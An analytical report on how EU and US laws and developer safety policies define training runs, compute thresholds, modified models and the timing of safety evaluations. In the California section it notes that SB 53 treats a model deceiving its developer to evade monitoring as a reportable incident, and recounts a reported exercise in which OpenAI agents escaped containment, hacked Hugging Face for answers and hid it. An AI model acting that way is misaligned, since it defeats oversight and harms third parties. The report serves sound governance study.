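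Together with the broad definition of a model, the extension could cover much newer products as well as old ones. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, a few weeks before the rules applied, and K2.5 in January 2026. If K2.5 is the same model as K2, Moonshot has until August 2027 to meet the general duties for it, but if the second stage of training was a new large pre-training run, those duties applied from the day of release.

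A similar argument could cover more capable models. Outside observers have inferred that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 share one pre-training run. GPT-4o was on the market in 2024, while GPT-5 appeared a few days after the rules took effect. If the observers are right, OpenAI could argue that all three are one model with a 2027 deadline, though there is no public sign that it has done so. The guidelines don't explicitly rule out this argument, but the Commission might well reject it, since lawmakers presumably meant the extension to give companies time to deal with past work.

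The law firm Clifford Chance concludes in *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) that if a third party significantly changes an older model after 2 August 2025, the rules should apply to that party, but only for the modified model. The original provider could make the same change and still have two years to comply.

### When another company modifies the model

A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the result only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of such a change, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original:

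C_mod > C_orig / 3

A third of K2's training compute is about 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The stage that produced K2.5 used 2.9 × 10^24, nearly three times as much. If another company had carried out that stage, it would have become a provider. Its duties would have covered only the modification, and would have included documenting the changes and summarising the new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, a company that exceeds the one-third limit must notify the Commission and take on all the safety duties.

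If a company doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, a fixed limit replaces the ratio. The limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original has systemic risk. Otherwise it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, the level above which the Commission generally treats a model that generates language as general-purpose. This second limit is very strict. Thomson Reuters spent about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP on continued pre-training of an Alibaba model, roughly 7% of the original's estimated compute. That is well within the ratio but more than seven times the fixed limit of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. A company's status can therefore depend on whether the original developer published enough information for others to estimate the model's compute.

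The one-third test also leaves a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. If one company trains a base model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the addition is only 22% of the original. Under the indicative test, the second company is not a provider, and the first company's own model never crossed the threshold, so neither has a clear duty to notify. Erben and colleagues would require notice here once the combined total was reasonably certain to exceed the threshold. Without such a rule, the Commission could still decide that the change was significant despite the ratio, or could itself designate the model as posing systemic risk.

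Under an earlier draft, which the Commission released for consultation in April 2025, modifications by the original provider could also create a new model, according to a comparison by the law firm Orrick, *EU Commission* (2025). The likely reason is that a large amount of further training changes a model regardless of who does it. The Act's preamble also refers to models being modified into new ones without specifying by whom.

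The final guidelines treat other companies that modify a model separately because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how their large modifications will change the risk. An original provider knows about its own changes and, if its model has systemic risk, must continuously assess that risk as it makes them. This is a good reason to treat the two differently for models with systemic risk, but a weaker one for smaller models, whose providers have no such duty.

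### Judging a new model by its behaviour

Compute is only an indirect sign that a model has changed. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models*, a companion study in the same Joint Research Centre collection, proposes deciding whether a modified model is new by how differently it behaves from the original, regardless of how much compute the modification took.

This is closer to the Commission's criterion, which is a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It could also catch changes that the one-third test would miss. For example, DeepSeek R1-Zero's large gains in mathematics came from reinforcement learning that used at most about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. A company that achieved the same gains in this way on another developer's model would stay below the one-third limit.

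A behavioural test also has drawbacks. Someone must choose the tasks on which to compare the two models and decide how large a difference is enough. A model can also change gradually through many small updates, none of which looks significant compared with the previous version, so each new version should be compared with the last one that was fully assessed. The comparison can be made only after training, so a company cannot use the test to find out in advance that it will become a provider. The test would work better as a second check after training than as a replacement for a compute rule.

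### Review points in the Code of Practice

The Act requires continuous risk assessment but sets no timetable. Providers can find one in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that offers a recognised way to show compliance. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to models with systemic risk and ties reviews to several events.

| Review point | What a signatory does |
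|---|---|
| After notifying the Commission | Confirms a safety framework within four weeks, and at least two weeks before release |
| Trigger points during the model's life | Runs lighter tests, such as automated evaluations |
| Before first release in the EU | Completes a full risk assessment and a Model Report |
| Before releasing a change that undermines the report's safety case | Repeats the full assessment and updates the report |
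| Every six months, for its most capable models | Updates the report, with some exceptions |

Each company chooses its own trigger points and explains them in its framework. It can define them by elapsed time, training compute or stage of development, or by changes in who can use the model and with what tools. A company training continuously could, for example, run lighter tests after every 20% increase in cumulative compute and at least once a month. The compute trigger would catch a sudden expansion, and the monthly tests would catch slow changes that use little compute.

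The rule on changes after release matters most for successive versions of a model. The Code gives further post-training that materially alters a model's capabilities as one example of a reason to update the Model Report. If the company deliberately makes such a change, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model to users. For signatories, this removes much of the uncertainty about continued pre-training, because a large upgrade needs a new assessment even if the upgraded model is legally the same model.

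The company still decides whether a change is material. If it updates a model every few days, it could conclude each time that the latest change is not material. The six-monthly report limits how long small changes can accumulate, but it covers only the company's most capable models, and the company need not update the report if, for instance, it is about to release a more capable model.

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, signatories send their frameworks and Model Reports to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these rules. Providers that do not sign must show how they comply by other means. The Commission warns that they may face more requests for information, including requests about changes made to a model over its lifetime.

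A model can count as released before its public launch. In the Commission's view, a model is already on the market if its provider uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. A company that used a new model this way before launch could therefore reach the release review sooner than it expected. Purely experimental use would not bring the review forward.

### The position in late 2026

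The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can demand information, evaluate models, require providers to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law firm Sorainen reports that rules adopted on 20 July set out the procedure, including how the Commission can obtain access to a model for testing.

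On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, reports in the commentary *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about their safety duties. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. The questions covered how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). These duties apply after release, and the Commission can enforce them without first determining when a training run began or ended.

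The guidelines appear unchanged since 2025. The official publication page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), dates them to 18 July 2025. A law firm's update, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), gives April 2026 in one passage and July 2026 in another, but the rules it describes match the July 2025 text. The 2026 dates are therefore probably mistakes.

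There is no sign of a new threshold either. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the current threshold of 10^25 FLOP to 10^26, because the current one would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP, for dates up to August 2026, ranged from 25 to about 2,000. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. Amendments to the Act followed in July, and Mayer Brown's summary of them mentions no change to the threshold.

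The Commission has said little in public about individual models. Its announcement of the start of enforcement does not name any model designated as having systemic risk. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU, though a spokesman stressed in September that it could restrict or recall models in extreme cases. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the Commission treats a series of releases such as GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 as one model or several.

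Staff numbers may limit how closely the AI Office can follow so many versions. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. An open letter described by Uuk urges the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about their compute use and test results, because the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves.

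## United States rules: compute thresholds, releases and calendar deadlines

In 2023 the US government set out to collect information about large training runs before they took place, as the EU does now. President Trump ended this in January 2025, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws. All three laws cover models and companies based partly on training compute, but none requires notice of a planned run. Their duties apply when a company releases a model, when a calendar deadline arrives or when an incident occurs.

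### The 2023 order: planned training and large clusters

Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) told the Commerce Department to require reports on training and hardware. Companies that were developing powerful general-purpose models, or showed an intent to, had to describe any training under way or planned, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. These reports covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large cluster also had to report its location and computing power. A cluster counted as large if its machines were all in one data centre, were networked at over 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

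The cluster rule applied whether or not anyone had identified a training run. Through it, the government could learn where a large run was possible, since a cluster exactly at the limit would reach 10^26 operations in about a month at 40% utilisation. But the limit was ambiguous because the order did not specify the precision of the arithmetic. An H100 chip is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so the limit was about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits and 51,000 at 8 bits. Colossus 1, which had about 100,000 H100s in September 2024, was just under the limit at 16 bits and at nearly twice the limit at 8 bits.

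Developers could also spread a training job across several sites. Harned warned in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that distributed training might let a company train a frontier model without triggering the cluster rule. Four linked sites with 50,000 H100s each would have had 200,000 chips in total, but no single site would have reached the limit at 16-bit speed.

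### Commerce's plan for quarterly reports

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). The proposal dropped the single-site condition and counted any set of machines joined by data-centre links of more than 300 gigabits per second. It would have covered the four sites if the links between them were fast enough. It would probably have missed sites using a method such as Decoupled DiLoCo, which works over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

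On 15 January, April, July and October, companies would have reported any training run above 10^26 operations, or any large cluster, that they planned in the following six months. The Commerce Department would then have sent them questions and given them 30 days to answer. After its first report, a company with nothing to add would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters. The department thought at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

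Because each six-month window overlapped with the next, the government would have heard in advance about any run planned at least three months ahead. A run planned on shorter notice could have finished before the company had to report it. For example, a company that decided on a run on 20 April and finished it in May would not have owed its next report until July. According to the explanatory notes, reports would also cover the past quarter, so Commerce would still have learned of the run, but too late to ask about precautions. Such a case is realistic because the largest clusters can now perform 10^26 operations within days.

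The Commerce proposal defined a training run broadly, as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This settled which activities count as training, but not whether two stages make one run or two. If a developer pre-trained a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and continued months later with another 6 × 10^25, the total would be 1.3 × 10^26. That is above the threshold in the 2023 order, which counted the compute used to train a model. The proposal applied to any *run* above 10^26, so the developer could have argued that it had carried out two smaller runs and did not have to report either.

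The proposal was meant to carry out the order, so it lost its purpose when Trump revoked it. A new order, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, followed in 2026. It encourages developers to give the government access to advanced models 30 days before public release and explicitly rules out licensing or preclearance, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). An earlier outline had suggested 90 days. OpenAI has recently made about one numbered release every two months. At that pace, a 30-day window for every version would keep one under government review about half the time, and 90-day windows would overlap.

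### California counts every stage

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes operations from the original training run and from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. A company therefore can't stay under the threshold by releasing often.

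The definition also does not specify whether to count compute used to generate synthetic data, train teacher models or run branches that were later abandoned. It has no equivalent of the European Commission's formulas or its 30% margin. A model just below the threshold could fall under the law solely because the compute used to generate private synthetic data was counted.

SB 53 is also harder to apply when a company starts from another company's weights, because it defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use". If one company trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and a second adds 10^25, the total makes the result a frontier model. But the second company used only 10^25 operations itself, so it can argue that it is not a frontier developer and has no duties under the law.

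SB 53's threshold is also ten times as high as the EU's, and for some lineages that difference matters more than any rule about how to count training stages. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 are close to the EU's threshold, but SB 53 almost certainly covers neither, however their developers count. K3 would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations.

Most of the law's duties fall on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue, including affiliates, in the previous calendar year. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Unlike a compute forecast, the revenue figure is fixed by the time the year starts. But a heavily funded start-up with little revenue could train a very large model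 and have only the basic duties.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have put duties on developers before they began training. The governor vetoed it, and SB 53 left those duties out, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Planned training still matters under SB 53 because a company becomes a frontier developer once it has started training a model and intends to use enough compute. From then on, for instance, the law protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities. If the company has not decided how long to train, it may be hard to say when that protection begins.

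### What "substantially modified" means for a model that keeps changing

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Deploying means making the model available to a third party for purposes other than development or evaluation. The basic report includes details such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and their results, and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card containing this information is enough.

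SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides when a change is big enough to need a new report. Smaller frontier developers must also produce the report but need not publish a framework, so nobody has to define the term in their case.

Without some limit on which updates require a new report, a company that updated its model every five hours, as Cursor has done with Composer, would publish about 1,750 reports a year. But the limit can become meaningless depending on which earlier version each update is compared with. Suppose a developer counts a 10% increase in cumulative compute as substantial and releases an update every three weeks that adds 3%. If it compares each update with the version just before, it will never have to publish a new report, even though 17 updates will have increased cumulative compute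 by 65%. If it compares each update with the last version that had a report, the fourth update will need one. SB 53 allows either method. It also allows measures other than compute, which would better detect a short stage of reinforcement learning that greatly changes a model's abilities.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that under SB 1047, fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have produced a distinct covered model, while fine-tuning with less would have produced only a "derivative". This threshold is easier to apply than "substantially", and a company could have worked out in advance whether it would cross it. But it would have missed important changes that used less compute. Unless regulators added successive updates together, five rounds of 2 × 10^25 operations would not have produced a new model, even though they total 10^26.

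SB 53 gives each company's definition some force. A large developer that breaks its own framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days, so it could not quietly loosen its definition just before a big update. Outsiders would still struggle to check how the company applied the definition, because it does not have to disclose in its transparency report how much compute the model took or which earlier model it came from.

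A small update can also bring a model under the law. A model at 9 × 10^25 operations that gains 4 × 10^24 with each monthly update crosses 10^26 on the third. The developer has then deployed a frontier model for the first time and presumably has to report on it, though users may notice no change.

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and the two classes of developer. It has to consider whether a company can tell before training if the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The review does not have to cover the term "substantially modified".

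### Internal use and incidents

Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally, by default every three months. This requirement applies whether or not the developer considers the model finished, so it suits continual training well. OpenAI, for instance, used a version of GPT-5.5 internally before the weights were final, and an assessment of that use could have reached the state before the launch.

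The duty has two weaknesses. A developer may choose another "reasonable" schedule by telling the office in writing. The law also requires summaries of assessments the developer has made, but does not specify how often the developer must make them.

Incident reporting depends even less on how training is organised. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four types of incident involve actual harm, such as a death after model weights are stolen. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

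That last type excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an episode in which over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment and tried to hide what they had done. If the exercise was meant to provoke deception, the exclusion would seem to apply. If it was testing something else, OpenAI would have to judge whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, regardless of the number of updates since the last release.

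### New York and Illinois

New York's original RAISE Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would change it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces most of the act with the text of California's law, including the compute definition, the $500 million revenue test and the undefined phrase "substantially modified". It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

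New York allows developers only 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they determine that one has occurred or know enough to reasonably believe it has. A large developer needs the regulator's agreement to use a different schedule for its internal-use summaries. It must also file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and renew the statement every two years. As written, the statement lists the company, its main owners and its contacts, but includes nothing about models or training.

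New York's regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, could change that. It can decide what the statement must contain, make rules to implement the act and consider extra reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. It might therefore be able to define "substantially modified" for everyone, or ask for the compute used in each stage, without new legislation.

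Illinois has gone further than either state. Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The act has California's compute and revenue tests and a 72-hour incident deadline, and it requires large developers to renew their disclosure statement every year. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to publish a framework begins a year later. Read literally, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires reports on substantially modified models throughout 2027, before companies must explain to Illinois what they mean by "substantially modified", though most will already have an explanation in their California framework.

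Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither of the other states requires this. The auditor can't have a financial stake in the company, and payment can't depend on the result. The company must show the auditor unredacted versions of its published documents and any other necessary materials, then publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

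The audit should help most with frequent updates. An auditor can review a year's releases together and check whether the company applied its own definition consistently, which nobody can do from a single transparency report. But the audit tests compliance, so a company that chose a weak definition and followed it would pass. The auditor would have no statutory standard for judging the definition inadequate.

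Fines in New York and Illinois go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### Bills in Congress

Federal law could replace much of this. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and some proposals in Congress would override state rules. None has become law, and any bill not passed by early January 2027, when the new Congress begins, will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

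*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar, would regulate capabilities. It defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part of the definition includes systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it later that month, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026).

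A ban based on capabilities doesn't have to refer to a training run, but it requires tests, and nobody can test a model before training it. The clause on easy modification makes the limit even harder to locate, because a short stage of reinforcement learning can greatly improve a base model. The bill would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal regulator has rules in place, and the scope of that pause would need to be defined. Companies could keep improving existing models if the pause covered only new ones, but a pause on every update could also stop them from repairing faults.

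Anthropic has proposed regulating companies and models together. Quartz (2026) reports that its June 2026 framework would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations if the developer had over $500 million in AI revenue or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a rich laboratory with little revenue, which the state laws' revenue test would miss. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also recommends that developers publish regular risk reports on the company as a whole and a system card for each frontier model.

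In October a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress became public. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026). That power would depend on evidence about a particular model, whenever that evidence appeared. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording that overrode state laws.

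The bill they meant may have been the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published in June. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes binding requirements for "large frontier developers" with over $500 million in annual revenue, so the company is the main regulated unit. The draft would also bar states, for three years, from regulating how companies build AI systems. The Institute for Law & AI stressed at the time that the sponsors had not yet introduced the bill and wanted comments first.

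### Which duties need an identifiable run

The table shows what triggers each duty in the federal order, the Commerce proposal and the state laws. "Large" means the developer also exceeds the $500 million revenue threshold.

| Rule | Threshold | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 operations | Planned or ongoing training | Ongoing reports |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^20 operations per second | Acquiring, building or possessing a cluster | None in the order |
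| Commerce proposal (2024) | Either of the above | A run or cluster planned within six months | Four fixed dates a year |
| California, New York, Illinois | 10^26 operations | Release of a new or substantially modified model | No later than release |
| California, New York, Illinois | 10^26 operations, large | Assessment of risk from internal use | Every three months, or another schedule |
| California | 10^26 operations | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk |
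| New York, Illinois | 10^26 operations | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk |
| New York | 10^26 operations, large | Developing, deploying or operating a model in the state | Filing renewed every two years |
| Illinois | 10^26 operations, large | Developing, deploying or operating a model in the state | Filing renewed every year |
| Illinois | 10^26 operations, large | The calendar | Yearly audit from 2028 |

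If a developer trained continuously and nobody could say where one run ended, reports on planned training would be the first to fail. Cluster reports would still work, but no state has adopted them. Incident reports, periodic filings, internal-use summaries and audits would be largely unaffected. How well release reports worked would depend on how each company defined a substantial change.

All the state duties still depend on someone establishing, at least once, that a model's training compute has passed 10^26 operations. After that, the exact boundaries of a training run matter much less. In California and New York, a company that "has trained" a frontier model remains a frontier developer whatever it does next, and a model already over the threshold stays over it through every later update. Disputes over the count are most likely when a company first approaches the threshold or starts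 again from new weights.

The state laws require no warning before training. A large developer could train a much more capable model and keep it for its own use without having to produce a release report. The state might first learn of the model from a quarterly summary of internal risks, and only if the company had assessed those risks.

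## When AI developers run their safety evaluations

Under California's SB 53, each large developer decides which changes to a model call for a new report, so the timing of many safety tests depends on the company's own policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve developers that have published such policies. The first policies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for new tests after a set amount of growth in effective compute. Anthropic has since moved to reports at regular intervals, while OpenAI now ties testing mainly to releases and Google DeepMind ties it mainly to levels of capability.

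### Effective compute as a trigger

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model's effective compute has increased K-fold if the model has improved on the relevant tasks as much as the baseline model would have with K times the training compute. To measure this, a developer works out how the baseline's scores rise with compute, tests the new model, and finds how much compute the baseline would have needed to match it.

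If the gains from extra compute and from better methods multiply, then

E = C × A

where E is the growth in effective compute, C is the growth in training compute, and A is how many times more efficient the new methods are. Moonshot put Kimi K3 at about 2.5 times the efficiency of K2. Training K3 with only 1.6 times K2's compute would therefore have raised effective compute fourfold.

Companies had good reason to space their tests by multiples of compute rather than fixed amounts. Under the scaling laws, each fourfold increase in compute tends to reduce a model's loss by a similar proportion, whether the model is small or large. Tests spaced this way therefore come at roughly equal steps in performance.

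A multiple also makes it easy to build in a safety margin. Anthropic's first policy required tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, with a sixfold buffer. A model that passed was supposed to need at least six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. After a fourfold increase, when the next test was due, it would still need 1.5 times as much. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in 2024 because the science of evaluation could not support such a precise buffer.

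### The first intervals

Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, "including if this occurs mid-training", and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools (quoted in *Anthropic announcing our updated responsible scaling policy*). OpenAI (2023) published its first Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

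The last column of the table shows how many tests the compute trigger alone would require before a new model reached 100 times the effective compute of the last one tested.

| Policy | Growth in effective compute | Time limit | Tests on the way to 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2023) | 4 times | 3 months | 3 |
| OpenAI (2023) | More than 2 times | None fixed | 6 |
| Google DeepMind (2024) | 6 times | 3 months of fine-tuning | 2 |
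| Anthropic (2024) | 4 times | 6 months of post-training | 3 |

None of these triggers depends on where a training run begins or ends, so a developer that resumed pre-training from old weights would keep measuring growth since the last test. In that respect, the early policies suited continual training better than most later laws.

Compute-based triggers for safety evaluations covered post-training poorly. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pre-training but had no measure of how much fine-tuning and better prompting improved a model afterward, so it used elapsed time as a second trigger. It needed one because reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model while adding little to its training compute, as it did with DeepSeek's R1-Zero.

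### From three months to six

Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger in October 2024 but extended the time limit from three months to six. It explained that testing every three months had led its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and over improving their methods. It had also completed one round of tests three days late. Version 2.2 allowed about a month for a full assessment and the resulting decision, so a company on a three-month cycle would spend about a third of the year in formal assessment.

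Under the revised policy, a preliminary assessment determined whether a model needed a full one. A full assessment was required if the model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a full assessment, meaning that it had passed either the compute or the time limit. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could also order a full assessment at any time. Otherwise, the model needed no further testing.

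A full assessment had to include a forecast of how much further training might improve the results before the next round. If a model fell just below a danger threshold, the officer could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase. If Anthropic lacked the safeguards that a model required, it promised to compare any model still in pre-training with that one, and to pause the run if the new model caught up.

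*Anthropic announcing our updated responsible scaling policy* criticised the timing of Anthropic's assessments as too loose. Anthropic promised preliminary assessments "routinely" without saying how often, so it could miss a deadline without noticing. The commentary called for a clear commitment to a full assessment at least every six months.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and removed the effective-compute trigger. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. A system card accompanies a particular release, but the Risk Report assesses the company's models together, along with its safeguards, and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk.

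Each report covers every model that is publicly available on its coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models if Anthropic has determined that they pose significantly greater risks than the models in an earlier report, either from misalignment (a model acting on goals its developers did not intend) or from automating research. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research is covered automatically. The report must also review decisions made since the previous report to use such models internally.

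Two events require a separate analysis between reports:

- Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it determines is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.
- Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than every model it has analysed in public. It then has 30 days to publish.

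The 30 days start when Anthropic makes its determination, and the policy sets no deadline for doing so. A company could therefore use a much stronger model internally for weeks while still deciding how much stronger the model is.

However, Anthropic's choice of comparison is sound. It compares each new model with those it has already analysed, so small, unexamined updates eventually add up to a significant change. SB 53 lets developers compare each update only with the version just before it. Under Anthropic's policy, a system card counts as a public analysis, so each release with a risk section in its card resets the comparison. How much protection this gives depends on how thorough the card is.

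### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind use now

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) applies to each frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, to internal agents that substantially advance the frontier, and to incremental updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal group reviews the findings before deployment, and OpenAI publishes them with each frontier release. OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach in May 2026, when it published a separate document about its legal duties.

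At OpenAI's recent pace of about one numbered release every two months, this produces new published results more often than Anthropic's reports do. It can miss unexpected gains in smaller updates, because OpenAI can recognise such a gain only if it has already run some tests. The full process therefore depends on less resource-intensive tests that OpenAI runs on versions it expects to be unremarkable.

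Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is organised around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. The company runs early-warning evaluations meant to detect when a model is approaching such a level. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. These trigger a proportionate assessment when a risk is significant but not yet critical, as the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains. For models that could speed up AI research, Google DeepMind (2025) also extended its review to large-scale internal use.

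Google DeepMind can use a capability level to decide what to do after a test, but not when to run one, because it learns that a model has reached a level only by testing it. Lower levels make it more likely that a routine test will give a warning in time, but someone still has to schedule the test.

All three policies now cover some models that the public cannot use. But in a year with only small updates, Anthropic would still have to produce at least two reports, while policies triggered by a release or a capability level would not guarantee a new review of the company's safeguards.

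### Whether continual training caused the change

Anthropic attributed its 2026 rewrite to competition. It argued that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. Fixed dates suit a company that never stops training, but Anthropic's published explanations do not suggest that it adopted them for that reason.

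Williams and Freund give a second reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Under the old policy, crossing a capability threshold could force Anthropic to adopt expensive safeguards or even pause, which gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. The new policy no longer implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, and the Risk Reports partly compensated for this weaker promise.

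The July revision came closer to addressing constant change. Anthropic introduced the coverage date so that its staff would not have to work "very recent updates" into a long report at short notice. It wanted the reports to be more thorough than system cards and to stay applicable for several months. These reasons for fixing what a report covers at a particular date would apply equally to a company that trained a new model from scratch every month.

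The clearest link between post-training and fixed dates is in Anthropic's 2023 policy, which used a three-month limit for fine-tuning. The company later explained that it counted in calendar time because it could not measure the gains from fine-tuning precisely. OpenAI came close to citing continual training in its 2025 update, where it justified more automated testing partly by the faster pace of model improvements. Both companies were responding to frequent improvement, but neither argued that the training run had stopped being a usable unit of oversight.

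### How far a model can change between reports

Whether a six-month limit is weaker than the old fourfold trigger depends on the speed of progress. If effective compute grows g-fold each year, the number of months it takes to grow fourfold is

t = 12 × ln 4 / ln g

Anthropic illustrates its threshold for automated research with an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, so g is 9. Effective compute then grows fourfold in about 7.6 months, and a report every six months comes slightly sooner than a test under the old trigger would have. If progress runs at twice that rate, g is 81. Effective compute then grows fourfold in 3.8 months and ninefold in six, so a test required by the old policy would have been due well before the next report.

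Scheduling evaluations by calendar date therefore works worst when progress accelerates, which is also when a late warning would do the most harm. Anthropic can publish after three months instead of six, but this is optional. A significant jump also calls for a separate analysis, but that depends on the company's own judgement.

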